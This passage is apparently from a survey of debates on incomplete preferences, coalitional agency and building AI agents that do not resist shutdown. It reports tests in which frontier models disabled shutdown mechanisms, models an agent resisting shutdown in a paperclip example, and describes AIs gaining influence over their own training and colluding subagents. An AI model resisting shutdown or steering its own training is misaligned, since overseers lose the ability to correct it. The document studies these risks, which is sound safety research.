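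The dean's candidate, whose preferences are cyclic, could also avoid the money pump by planning, but only by choosing x over z at the end, against their own preference. An agent with gaps uses its plan only to choose between options when it prefers neither. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, accept that money-pump arguments against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, uses a puzzle about choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari to argue, like Thornley, that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

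Gustafsson objects that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on what happened earlier. When the agent holds anchovy and someone offers mushroom, the pepperoni is gone and should no longer matter. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, answers that depending on the past in this way may make the agent irrational in some sense, but that anyone building an AI only has to know whether it can make a plan and stick to it, which it clearly can.

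Thornley also argues that no theorem makes up for the weakness of the money pumps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the best-known candidate, connects the four axioms to expected utility maximization but does not concern losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent that keeps gaps in its preferences.

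### Agents that can't look ahead

The Caprice Rule helps only an agent with foresight. Wentworth and Lorell had allowed for short-sighted agents that rely on a designer or a training process to plan for them. Thornley agrees that a designer might then want to fill the gaps in the agent's preferences, but argues that this doesn't always reduce the agent's losses.

Suppose a short-sighted agent has to choose between mushroom and anchovy. In half of all cases, taking anchovy would bring a later chance to swap it for mushroom with a free drink. In the other half, taking mushroom would bring a later chance to swap it for anchovy with a free drink. The agent misses a better version of its own pizza if it takes mushroom in the first case or anchovy in the second. If it takes mushroom with probability p, the chance of this is

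0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Filling the gap between mushroom and anchovy changes only p, so it doesn't help. If the first case has a probability of 0.6 instead, the designer can reduce the chance of a loss to 0.4 by making the agent always take anchovy. To reduce it further, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and then the agent can follow the Caprice Rule.

This example is less damaging to Wentworth and Lorell than it looks, because the agent has other gaps that the designer could fill. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it has no preference. The designer could leave the first choice to the coin but make the agent accept a pizza with a drink whenever it gets the offer:

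| Final pizza | All gaps open | Drinks always accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 3/8 | 2/8 |
| Mushroom with a drink | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| Anchovy | 3/8 | 2/8 |
| Anchovy with a drink | 1/8 | 2/8 |

The chance of a loss in Thornley's sense is still 0.5, but both subagents gain because the agent now gets a drink twice as often and the balance between mushroom and anchovy is unchanged. The new preferences also fit a utility function, with the two plain pizzas tied below the two that come with drinks. So the argument for filling gaps still holds for short-sighted agents, and Thornley's case depends on the agent having foresight.

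### Planning when the trades are uncertain

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that a rule much like Thornley's avoids dominated strategies in any finite decision tree, including trees with chance events. The rule builds on the philosopher Richard Bradley's rule of strong maximality. An agent following Bradley's rule drops every option it likes less than another, then drops any option it considers exactly as good as one it has dropped, and may choose any option that remains. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, showed that at least one option always remains if and only if no cycle of the agent's preferences and ties includes a strict preference.

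Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans. A plan is permissible if it meets two conditions:

- It is strongly maximal among the plans still open to the agent.
- No other plan that meets the first condition was a better choice at an earlier point.

In the souring pump, an agent holding anchovy can keep it or swap it for mushroom, and both plans meet the first condition. But at the start, ending with anchovy was acceptable and ending with mushroom was not, because pepperoni was still available. The second condition therefore rules out the swap.

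Petersen proves that when an agent knows the whole decision tree, a plan acceptable at the start stays acceptable, and any plan acceptable later was acceptable at the start. So the agent never ends up with a worse result than another it could have had. This holds whether the agent makes a fresh plan at each step or reasons backward from the last choice, although Bradley's original rule can fail for an agent that reasons backward.

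When the tree includes chance events, the result holds for an agent that keeps making new plans, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. For an agent that reasons backward, the result holds without this restriction, so it also covers puzzles in which somebody predicts the agent's later choice and acts on that prediction before the agent chooses.

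Wentworth objected to the Caprice Rule on the grounds that real agents don't know which trades will come. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they can't tell whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Wentworth suspected that the results from small decision trees depend on assuming that many possible trades have no chance of happening.

Thornley answered by treating an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent will later be offered pepperoni, and it would accept with probability q. Swapping mushroom for anchovy is then a gamble that yields pepperoni with probability 0.5q and anchovy otherwise. If the agent prefers this gamble to mushroom, it swaps; if it has no preference, neither choice is dominated. The same method works for larger trees. If the agent's model leaves out a trade, the agent won't know what it missed, so the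 loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

A commenter objected that keeping the mushroom pizza should still count as a mistake, because a plan is worse than another if it sometimes does worse and never does better. The agent could instead swap mushroom for anchovy, then take pepperoni if the offer comes. If it keeps mushroom, half the time it has mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. The rest of the time, it has mushroom instead of anchovy, which is neither better nor worse.

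Thornley replied that this standard produces cycles. Francis and Gustafsson give an example, shown here with pizzas, in which three states of the world are equally likely:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom |
| Second | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| Third | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni |

The first gamble beats the second because it gives pepperoni instead of mushroom in state 1, and in the other two states the gambles give pizzas that are unranked relative to each other. In the same way, the second beats the third in state 2, and the third beats the first in state 3. An agent that followed the commenter's standard would have the same problem as the dean's candidate.

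Francis and Gustafsson defend a different standard, stochastic dominance, which compares only the chances of each outcome and ignores the states in which they occur. The three gambles are then equally good, since each gives every pizza a one-in-three chance. But this standard does condemn some agents with gaps. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin both when it can swap mushroom for anchovy and when it can swap anchovy for pepperoni, and the second offer has a 50% chance of coming. Compare this with making the first swap three quarters of the time and always accepting pepperoni:

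| Final pizza | A coin toss at each choice | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4/8 | 2/8 |
| Pepperoni | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Anchovy | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The alternative moves a quarter of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni and leaves the probability of anchovy unchanged, just as the pizza contract does. Thornley's agent can avoid the waste if it compares whole plans, including the odds of any coin tosses. It will then always accept at least one of the two swaps, either anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell's contracts have the same form, because they always drop at least one of the two vetoes. An agent that compares whole plans therefore gets the benefit of a contract without making one, which Thornley takes to show that contracts are unnecessary. His critics think the agent has still filled the gap in its preferences, only without a contract.

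### Do arbitrary choices fill the gaps?

One critic described the Caprice Rule as a lazy way of completing preferences, because each arbitrary choice commits the agent to a ranking it didn't have before. Thornley partly agreed, but pointed out that the agent's preferences would become complete only after it had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

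For example, an agent with subagents A and B might choose twice among plans P, Q and R. P favours A, and R is the plan B likes best. The agent may arbitrarily start with any of the three. If it starts with P, it can no longer choose R, because P followed by R is worse for A than Q twice, and no better for B. It has to choose P again or switch to Q.

Petersen calls this worry trammelling, which he defines as repeated choice shrinking the set of permissible options. He argues that the set hasn't shrunk here, because P followed by R was never a permissible plan and the agent could pick any plan that was. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along.

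Wentworth was not persuaded. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences, so all the trammelling happens at once. AI safety depends on how a system behaves after that choice, so the possibility that it could have picked another plan offers little reassurance.

Petersen replied that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that picks anchovy from a menu of mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy may pick pepperoni from the same menu the next day. Treating anchovy and pepperoni as tied would also mispredict the agent, because it might still pick pepperoni if the anchovy came with a free drink.

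Petersen's description is better before the agent has chosen a plan, because any single utility function would wrongly exclude some of the things the agent might do. Once an AI has chosen one long plan, Wentworth's description is better. Each of the permissible plans for A and B maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, so an observer who sees only the finished plan can't tell the agent from one that had those weights all along. More data may not settle the question, since *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that testing whether choices fit a single set of preferences becomes computationally hard once those preferences may be incomplete.

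Petersen concedes that some trammelling occurs when the agent comes across options it had never considered. For example, it might choose anchovy over pepperoni, believing the choice is final, and then find that it can swap the anchovy for mushroom, which it likes less than pepperoni. It has to keep the anchovy to avoid ending up with something worse than what it turned down. Its earlier choice therefore determines which of the two it takes, even though it has never ranked anchovy against mushroom.

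He proves that this has a limit. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, the choice between the best options of different classes stays arbitrary, however many new options appear. For example, if mushroom and pepperoni form one class, and anchovy with and without a drink form another, the agent can always choose either pepperoni or anchovy with a drink. If the new trades lead only to options the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs.

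The proof covers trees without chance events and assumes that the options divide into such classes. Ordinary gaps usually don't allow this. John and David rank sausage above both mushroom and anchovy, so sausage would have to share a class with each, but mushroom and anchovy can't be in the same class. A bribe large enough to overcome any gap has the same effect as the sausage. Petersen's limit therefore applies only to agents with gaps that no improvement can overcome, and Thornley's proposal for safe AI is to build such an agent.

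### An AI that does not resist shutdown

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve much afterwards. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) cite tests in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

It is hard to keep an agent with complete preferences neutral about shutdown. Suppose the agent doesn't care whether it gets a particular short life or a particular long one. Because its preferences are complete, the two are exactly tied, so the slightest improvement to either life gives it a reason to seek shutdown or resist it. If the agent instead had a gap in its preferences between the two lives, the gap would remain after such an improvement.

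In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) therefore looked for preferences that would leave an agent useful but willing to be switched off. The 2025 version of the proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. A POST-agent ranks many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but never ranks a longer trajectory against a shorter one.

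Thornley defines a lack of preference between two options as choosing between them at random. (Wentworth's committee instead keeps what it has, but some choices have no default.) To train this behaviour, developers give the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. Without that memory, the agent can vary its choices only by randomizing.

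This might seem to produce an agent that resists shutdown half the time. Thornley's answer is that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between a certain early shutdown and a certain late one. Whatever it does, both remain possible, and it can only change the odds. In his example, the agent cares about nothing but paperclips:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
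|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown takes time in which the agent could have made one paperclip, but it makes a longer life much more likely. An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. A POST-agent compares the two actions separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip instead of 0 if shutdown comes early, and 3 instead of 2 if it comes late. So the POST-agent allows shutdown, even though it has a goal nobody wanted.

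This reasoning also assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley expects any competent agent to meet this condition. For example, someone who is happy with any flavour of ice cream wouldn't bribe the shop to rig a wheel that picks the flavour. The result covers only cases in which resisting means giving something up and brings no compensating benefit at any given length of life.

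Comparing the actions separately for each length can look like a fallacy. Suppose a shady stranger offers to protect a parked car for $10. Whether or not the windshield is broken, the owner would rather have kept the money, but paying makes a broken windshield less likely, so the owner should pay. Thornley replies that the owner prefers paying $10 and having an intact windshield to paying nothing and having a broken one, whereas the POST-agent has no such preference for a longer life.

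Surprisingly, it follows that the agent's preferences are complete once it is deployed. Under some further conditions, it acts like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. Its preferences between whole lives still have gaps, but it can rank the gambles in every choice it actually faces. So the agent could act on a single goal and still have the gaps that keep it from resisting shutdown.

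Wentworth models such an agent as a set of subagents, one for each possible shutdown time, each caring only about what happens if shutdown comes then. If a late shutdown would be far more productive than an early one, the subagents might agree to prevent the early one in return for some favour when the situation is reversed. Petersen accepts that such collusion would be the first big obstacle to building preference gaps out of subagents, but denies that an agent with gaps has to contain subagents.

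So far, experiments have tested whether training can produce the random choices. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland, Roman and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from simple reinforcement-learning agents to language models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the simpler setting, a small grid in which an agent collects coins and can press buttons that delay its shutdown. The experimenters measure how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible times until shutdown, and how many coins it collects compared with the most it could have collected in that time. Thornley reports that the method worked well for simple agents. But these tests don't show whether a capable agent that could rewrite its own preferences would leave the gaps in place.

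Benavoli and colleagues would handle shutdown without preference gaps, by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh it. In terms of subagents, this is a merger in which one member has infinitely more weight than the others. Benavoli and colleagues instead want to use incomplete preferences to learn what people value. Developers usually train a model by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose may answer differently the next time, and the model will treat the inconsistency as irrationality.

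### Whether the agent would keep its gaps

In an early version of his proposal, Thornley conceded that an agent may have no reason to keep its preference gaps even if they do it no harm, and he called this a serious limitation. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences. An agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom won't want to start preferring mushroom, because its future self would then choose what it now considers the worse pizza. But if it has a gap between pepperoni and anchovy, it has no such objection to starting to prefer anchovy, because it doesn't now consider anchovy worse.

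If the agent in the paperclip example came to rank all lives by the total number of paperclips, it would switch from allowing shutdown to resisting it. The agent has little reason to guard against this change, because its current preferences treat each of the longer lives that might result as no worse than a shorter one. Other forces may push towards filling the gap, such as further training for another purpose or a deal between subagents. Wentworth noticed that in all of Thornley's counterexamples, the agent was at best indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them.

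Another critic thinks that gaps are fragile for a simpler reason. Adding almost any rule for breaking deadlocks turns an agent with gaps into an ordinary utility maximizer. Every capable agent with incomplete preferences therefore has an equally capable counterpart with complete preferences, and the counterpart is often simpler. If training favours simplicity, it may produce the counterpart first.

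The conditions in Thornley's 2025 paper partly protect gaps in preference. A POST-agent won't sacrifice resources to make a longer life more likely, so it shouldn't sacrifice them to change its preferences in a way that would have this effect. But by the same logic, it won't sacrifice them to stop someone else from making such a change if the only effect is on how long it lives.

Thornley has considered two ways to give the agent its own reason to keep its preference gaps. The first comes from the philosopher Tim L. Williamson, who argues that filling a gap often leads an agent to make other choices that it now considers bad. Thornley was not convinced by the short version of this argument. The second is to train the agent to value its present pattern of preferences for its own sake, by penalizing it in many different environments for changing those preferences. Thornley wrote that he wouldn't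 want to rely on this.

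## The view that a capable agent stays a coalition

Thornley's agent would need special training to make it protect the gaps in its preferences. Richard Ngo thinks an agent's goals may protect themselves. If each goal behaves like a subagent, it has a reason to defend its influence over what the agent does. *Coalitional agency* (Ngo 2024) describes an agent that stays a coalition for this reason. Its subagents still make deals, but about how the agent will make decisions, and each subagent keeps some control afterwards.

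### Goals that defend themselves

Ngo had earlier argued that AIs will systematize their goals as they become more intelligent, which means reinterpreting many goals as instances of a few simpler ones. In the extreme case, the agent wants only to fill the universe with copies of some simple pattern. But once an agent has changed its goals, it won't want to change them back, so it has a reason to be conservative before changing them.

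An agent can't be completely conservative either, because its goals depend on concepts that it may outgrow. Ngo's example is a medieval believer who wants above all for their soul to go to heaven, and then learns that there are no souls. They could drop the goal or adopt a similar one, such as avoiding torture while alive. If they kept the original goal, they would have to base their actions on increasingly convoluted hypotheticals in which God exists.

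To describe how an agent trades these pressures off, Ngo makes three assumptions:

- An agent's goals act like subagents that understand their situation and pursue their own interests, including their own survival.
- The agent also has a goal of systematizing its other goals, and bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they develop.
- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

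Ngo considers an objection to the assumption that subagents understand their own situation. When he wrote, people still debated whether whole AI systems had this understanding, so attributing it to their parts was even more speculative. He answers that internal conflicts in humans are hard to describe without assuming some such awareness, and that what happens inside one type of agent often happens in others. He finds the assumption plausible for large subagents, such as a whole worldview, and less so for small ones. This limits the theory a good deal, because a small subagent such as a taste for pepperoni can make an agent refuse a trade but probably can't notice that a planned change to the agent would remove it.

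The objection to the second assumption is that AIs don't control how training changes them. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to improve its results, changes the network whether or not the changes serve its current goals. Ngo replies that AIs will gain influence over their training in the long run. They could select or write the data they train on, persuade people to change the training, or choose what to try and what to think about based on how training will then change them.

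The hardest objection is that subagents may have no reason to keep a deal that nobody outside enforces. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses among plans P, Q and R, and A and B have agreed to take turns, with P one time and R the next. If A insists on P when it is time for R, it gains 10 at once but nothing later, because B then vetoes everything. If A keeps the deal, it gets 0 now, then 10 at the next choice and at every second choice after that. Keeping the deal is worth it to A only if there is always at least a 62% chance of a further choice.

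Ngo considers a harder case, in which an agent's earlier self made the commitment and can't retaliate if the later self breaks it. The earlier self may also have been badly mistaken, so that keeping the commitment requires a large sacrifice, and too unsophisticated to predict whether its successor would keep it. Ngo tentatively answers with an argument from symmetry: if an agent breaks its past self's commitments, its future self might equally break the ones it makes now. Agents gain a lot from being able to trust themselves, so many might converge on keeping their word. He adds that once an agent has become smarter and wealthier, fulfilling its past wishes usually takes only a small share of its resources. He leaves whether such a point of convergence exists as a question for further research.

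If the three assumptions hold, an agent's goals change, but the result depends heavily on its starting goals. A fairly unintelligent subagent could keep a lot of influence because it secured it early. A subagent that shares human aims might gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never does. An agent with a single simple goal is then a limiting case in which the drive to systematize has an overwhelmingly strong bargaining position.

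### Dividing a cake

In 2025 Ngo returned to the subject and argued directly against merging. Suppose Alice and Bob are expected utility maximizers, each with utility proportional to how much cake they have, and there are ten cakes. By Harsanyi's theorem, an expected utility maximizer that respects their shared preferences has to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has even a slightly larger weight gets all ten cakes. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to who gets the cakes, and the offer of one extra crumb could make it give everything to either of them.

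A coin toss would give Alice and Bob an expected five cakes each, but the loser would have a strong reason to back out. They might also want the merged agent to care about fairness, but a weighted sum of their utilities can't represent that.

One commenter replied that this doesn't take linear utility seriously. If Alice values the tenth cake as much as the first, she should be happy to risk getting nothing for a slightly better average. Suppose that half the time the agent can make either twelve cakes for Alice or eight for Bob, and the other half the reverse. Splitting the ingredients evenly would give each five cakes on average. An agent that weights their utilities equally always bakes for whoever would get twelve, so each gets six on average.

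The all-or-nothing result also disappears if each additional cake adds less utility than the one before. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of their numbers of cakes, equal weights give them five each, and doubling Alice's weight gives her eight and Bob two. So the example depends on a flat Pareto frontier. Another commenter pointed out that any merger that wastes nothing still produces an expected utility maximizer, though it may need a coin toss first.

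Ngo agreed with this as a description of the ideal case, but thinks the approach falls apart when conditions are even slightly worse:

- Alice and Bob have a reason to lie. If the agent bakes for whoever's cakes are easier to make, each will say that theirs are.
- Once one of them realizes that no more cake is coming, they have a reason to abandon the deal.
- Outsiders can exploit the agent's indifference. If a friend of Alice's offers it cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, the agent may start spending Bob's share of the resources on her.

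Ngo compares the problem to a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions alone, their choices will sometimes clash. It would be more efficient for one of them to make every decision and give full weight to the other's wishes. But few people would agree to this, because nothing would stop the spouse in charge from ignoring those wishes later. In his view, agents often can't merge into a fully consistent agent without concentrating power in a way they would reject beforehand, so they accept some inefficiency to keep some control.

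A commenter suggested that two AIs could get around this by jointly supervising the construction of a new one. They would check that it runs the code they agreed on, then hand over all their resources and shut down, so neither would be left to break the deal. Ngo replied that this works if each AI's code contains an explicit utility function, but not if the AIs are neural networks that nobody can interpret. An AI could also pretend to be furious whenever it gets no cake, and then modify itself to make this true if the better terms are worth the change. The commenter thought a superintelligent AI could work out another AI's real goals from its history. Ngo doubts it, because smarter AIs would be better at deception as well as at detecting it.

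These objections apply more strongly to separate AIs than to subagents within one AI. Ngo himself says that subagents share many facts and experiences, which should make it harder for them to lie to each other. The loser of a coin toss can back out only if it survives the merger and keeps enough control to act. Overwriting the losing subagent prevents this, but the subagent would have to agree to the toss knowing that it would be overwritten if it lost.

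### Preferring a coin toss to both of its results

Ngo also draws on Scott Garrabrant, who thinks that an agent made of several parties may reasonably violate the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third one never changes which is better. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) rejects the axiom in favour of rules that maximize a geometric average. With two equally weighted subagents, this average is the square root of the product of their expected utilities. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that taking the root doesn't change which option ranks first, so the agent can compare products. The utilities need a zero point, which here is what each subagent gets without an agreement.

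Suppose plan Q is unavailable, so A and B have only P and R. P gives A 10 and B 0, and R gives A 0 and B 6, so both plans have a product of 0. A fair coin toss between them gives A an expected 5 and B an expected 3, for a product of 15, so the agent prefers the toss to either plan. This violates independence, which requires that if P and R are equally good, mixing each of them half and half with R gives two equally good options. Mixing P with R gives the coin toss, with a product of 15, while mixing R with itself gives R, with a product of 0.

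Garrabrant's own example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice would like Atlanta and Bob would like Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger. There is also an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like far more than either. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. These numbers fit the story:

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
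|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 16.4 | 36.08 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 17.2 | 34.4 |

If California were out of the question, the couple would choose Boston. But while the California job is still possible, they plan to move to Atlanta if it falls through, because Bob already has an 80% chance of getting what he wants most.

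Suppose the job falls through and somebody offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. If they accepted, they would be paying to undo their own plan. Garrabrant says they would refuse, because they still give weight to the world in which Bob got the job. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it keeps following the policy it would have chosen before it learned how things turned out.

One commenter argued that the couple doesn't need a new theory of rationality, since an ordinary utility function could count "Atlanta after a lost job" as a different outcome from plain "Atlanta". This works for any one case, but the couple's choice also depends on the odds. With the numbers above, if the chance of the job were 10% instead of 80%, they would plan to fall back on Boston. The utility function would have to change with the probabilities, which defeats much of its purpose. Another commenter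 said that Bob should take Boston and compensate Alice, leaving both better off. Garrabrant agreed that they should if they could do so efficiently, but he had picked a large decision because compensation would be difficult.

An agent that makes several choices in a row can leave all its subagents worse off than if it had kept to its first choice. Suppose plan Q is no longer available to A and B, but a poor compromise, S, gives A 4 and B 2. The product for S is 8, so the agent prefers the coin toss. If the coin selects P and the agent then considers only what is still possible, P scores 0 and S scores 8, so it drops P and carries out S. It would do the same if the coin selected R. A and B are therefore certain to get 4 and 2, although following through on the toss would have been worth 5 and 3 to them. If S weren't available but another toss were, the agent would give something up for a second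 toss, and then for a third.

A version of this problem arises in ethics for ex-ante prioritarianism, the view that we should give extra weight to whoever has the worst prospects. Gustafsson (2021) argues in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* that this view can prescribe a series of choices that lowers everyone's expected well-being. Maximizing the product of expected utilities is a rule of the same kind, because a given gain raises the product more when it goes to the party with the lower expected utility.

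*On The Independence Axiom* explains where the trouble comes from, using a result that Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond considered agents that always carry out their plans and that judge each choice only by what is still possible. Any agent that does both must satisfy independence. An agent that violates it therefore has to give up one or the other:

- A resolute agent picks the best overall plan and sticks to it, even when a later step looks bad in isolation. It carries out P if the coin selects P. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach.
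- A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later want and plans around that. It knows the toss would end in S, so it doesn't bother to toss. Nobody can pump it for money, but it may have to settle for a plan that it considers worse from the start.

Gustafsson's objection to Thornley's agent, that lost options should no longer matter, applies to the resolute agent too. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), by contrast, argues that these sequences of choices don't show that an agent is irrational if it values the gamble in its own right, and not only for its possible outcomes. A couple that cares about having given each other a fair chance seems to value the gamble in this way.

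A coalition may stick to its plan more easily than an agent that maximizes the product. If the coin selects P and this becomes the default, B would like to switch to S, but A vetoes the change. If the coin selects R, B vetoes the switch to S. The winning subagent enforces the result, so the plan doesn't depend on the loser's goodwill.

### Bargaining over how to decide

Agreeing on a policy for every situation would put A and B on the Pareto frontier, but Ngo considers this hopeless in practice because they can't foresee every situation. He thinks they should instead bargain over procedures for making decisions, which also apply to problems nobody thought of. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning each participant does best by following it honestly.

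His best-known example is the rule for sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. The cutter has a reason to make the pieces equal, and each can guarantee themselves half the cake by their own standards. But even this rule rewards some scheming. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, and Alice, who likes both equally, knows that Bob cares only about chocolate. She can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the piece with more chocolate, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake.

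One of the simplest procedures on Ngo's list lets each subagent make one type of decision alone. This protects a subagent even in situations it never considered, and the subagent doesn't have to trust any other within its own area. But the procedure can be wasteful. For example, if A makes one choice among P, Q and R and B makes the next, A picks P and B picks R, even though picking Q both times would be better for A and no worse for B.

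Subagents can also fight over the boundaries between their areas. *Coalitional agency* connects this to the economist Robin Hanson's idea of organizational rot, in which an organization's internal divisions gradually break down and it becomes dysfunctional. Such rot is more likely when every subagent weighs in on every decision. Clear boundaries and occasional reorganization would help, but the subagents may not trust a reorganization imposed from above.

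For questions of fact, Ngo proposes a prediction market inside the agent. The usual alternative, averaging the subagents' opinions and giving more weight to the confident ones, rewards exaggeration. If A thinks the chance of rain is 60% and knows that B will report 40%, A can report 80% to bring a simple average to 60%. In a market, subagents trade shares that pay out if it rains, so those with better information make money and those who exaggerate lose it. Subagents can specialize, and they profit from spotting inconsistencies in each other's prices. Ngo sees some support for this proposal in the result about negotiable reinforcement learning, where influence shifts towards whoever predicts better.

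The market is vulnerable to manipulation when a subagent cares how the agent acts on the price. If the agent carries out P whenever rain looks likely, A may keep buying shares in rain at a loss, because it gains more from P than it loses on the shares. The market therefore protects the agent's beliefs only if no subagent can afford to distort them for long.

Markets also work less well for choosing actions. A subagent can profit from predicting any single part of a plan, but to carry out the plan, it needs control over all the parts at once. Ngo therefore suggests an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and the winner receives the resulting reward. A subagent that expects a reward of 10 but bids 15 expects to lose 5 if it wins, which discourages it from overselling its plan. It may still bid less than 10 if it thinks the others will bid low, and the best plan can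 then lose. A commenter noted that a subagent might also overbid to mislead its rivals and benefit later. The auction also presupposes a reward that every subagent wants, and subagents with different goals may not have one.

Disagreements about goals have to be settled some other way, because no later event proves a goal right or wrong. Ngo favours voting here, particularly the random ballot, which the philosophers Toby Ord and Toby Newberry proposed for a moral parliament. It selects each voter's favourite option with a probability equal to that voter's share of the vote. If A and B have equal shares, they get P half the time and R half the time, which gives A an expected utility of 5 and B 3. Neither can do better by changing only its own vote. But if both vote for Q nine times out of ten and for R otherwise, both do better, with A expecting 5.4 and B 3.3.

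Deals like this also make threats possible. Suppose another plan gives A 9 and B −6. If A announces that it will vote for this plan unless B cooperates, B's expected utility from the ballot falls to 0, and B would accept almost any offer. Carrying out the threat would lower A's expected utility only from 5 to 4.5. Ngo acknowledges this weakness and says that voters will start from extreme positions to win more concessions.

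Majority voting between two options at a time avoids this problem, but it can let whoever sets the order of the votes decide the outcome. If the three subagents from Condorcet's example first choose between x and y, x wins and then loses to z. If they start with y and z, y wins and then loses to x.

The computer scientist Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir objects that being incentive-compatible rules out very little. For any procedure in which participants scheme, we can build a new one that uses their reported preferences to carry out the same scheming for them, so they have no reason to lie. Economists call this the revelation principle. The new procedure leads to the same results as the old one, including the same waste.

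Sudhir also thinks that Ngo confuses mechanisms with outcomes. A weighted sum of the subagents' utilities describes the outcome of a good mechanism, whatever that mechanism is, and nobody claims that subagents would merge by simply reporting their utilities. In an ideal market, for example, with perfect competition, equal information and no transaction costs, traders never state their utilities, yet the result maximizes some weighted sum of them. On this view, a coalition that works well already behaves like a single agent, and friction between its members only makes it behave less like one.

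This is a strong reply to the claim that coalitions are a different kind of agent, but it doesn't answer Ngo's practical point. Subagents that don't trust each other may have no frictionless mechanism available, and then the waste is part of how the agent behaves. An observer who modelled A and B as one maximizer would expect them to choose Q twice, and would be wrong if the two had divided the decisions between them.

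Ngo suggests that subagents bargain over procedures in the same way as over outcomes, so the procedure they end up with would depend on the bargaining solution. He hopes that idealized bargainers would often converge on a mixture of markets, auctions and votes, and that the market prices could then count as the agent's beliefs and the votes as its goals. He calls this work vague and tentative, and nobody has yet proved that bargainers would converge in this way.

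### Would a coalition choose a leader?

One critic thinks coalitions are unstable. Subagents that bargain in Garrabrant's way could pick a leader at random, and the agent would become an ordinary expected utility maximizer. The critic also argues that as subagents cooperate more closely, they turn into parts of a system with one purpose, and compares them to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms so dependent on one another that it looks like a single jellyfish.

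Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier. Whether this is true depends on what the subagents want. A and B would expect 5 and 3 from a random leader, and both could do better by mostly choosing Q. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of the number of cakes they get, a random leader gives each an expected utility of about 1.6, and an even split gives each 2.2. But in Ngo's original cake example, where utility is linear, a random leader gives each an expected five cakes out of ten, which is on the frontier. His reply is therefore wrong for the example he used to argue against merging.

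Instead of handing control to A or B, the subagents would also do better to hand it to an agent that maximizes A's utility plus 1.5 times B's, which would always choose Q. That agent wastes nothing, so Ngo's case against collapse then depends on his other arguments, that the subagents can't trust one another enough to build such an agent or foresee enough to agree on its weights.

Ngo concedes that coalitions tend to collapse, as when countries become dictatorships, but adds that such countries tend to lose out to those that avoid this. A commenter doubted that this would last, since democracies have been dominant only since the eighteenth century and may lose their advantage once AI can do most human work. In any case, the comparison supports Ngo only if AIs with a coalition inside them outcompete those with a single goal, which is the point in dispute.

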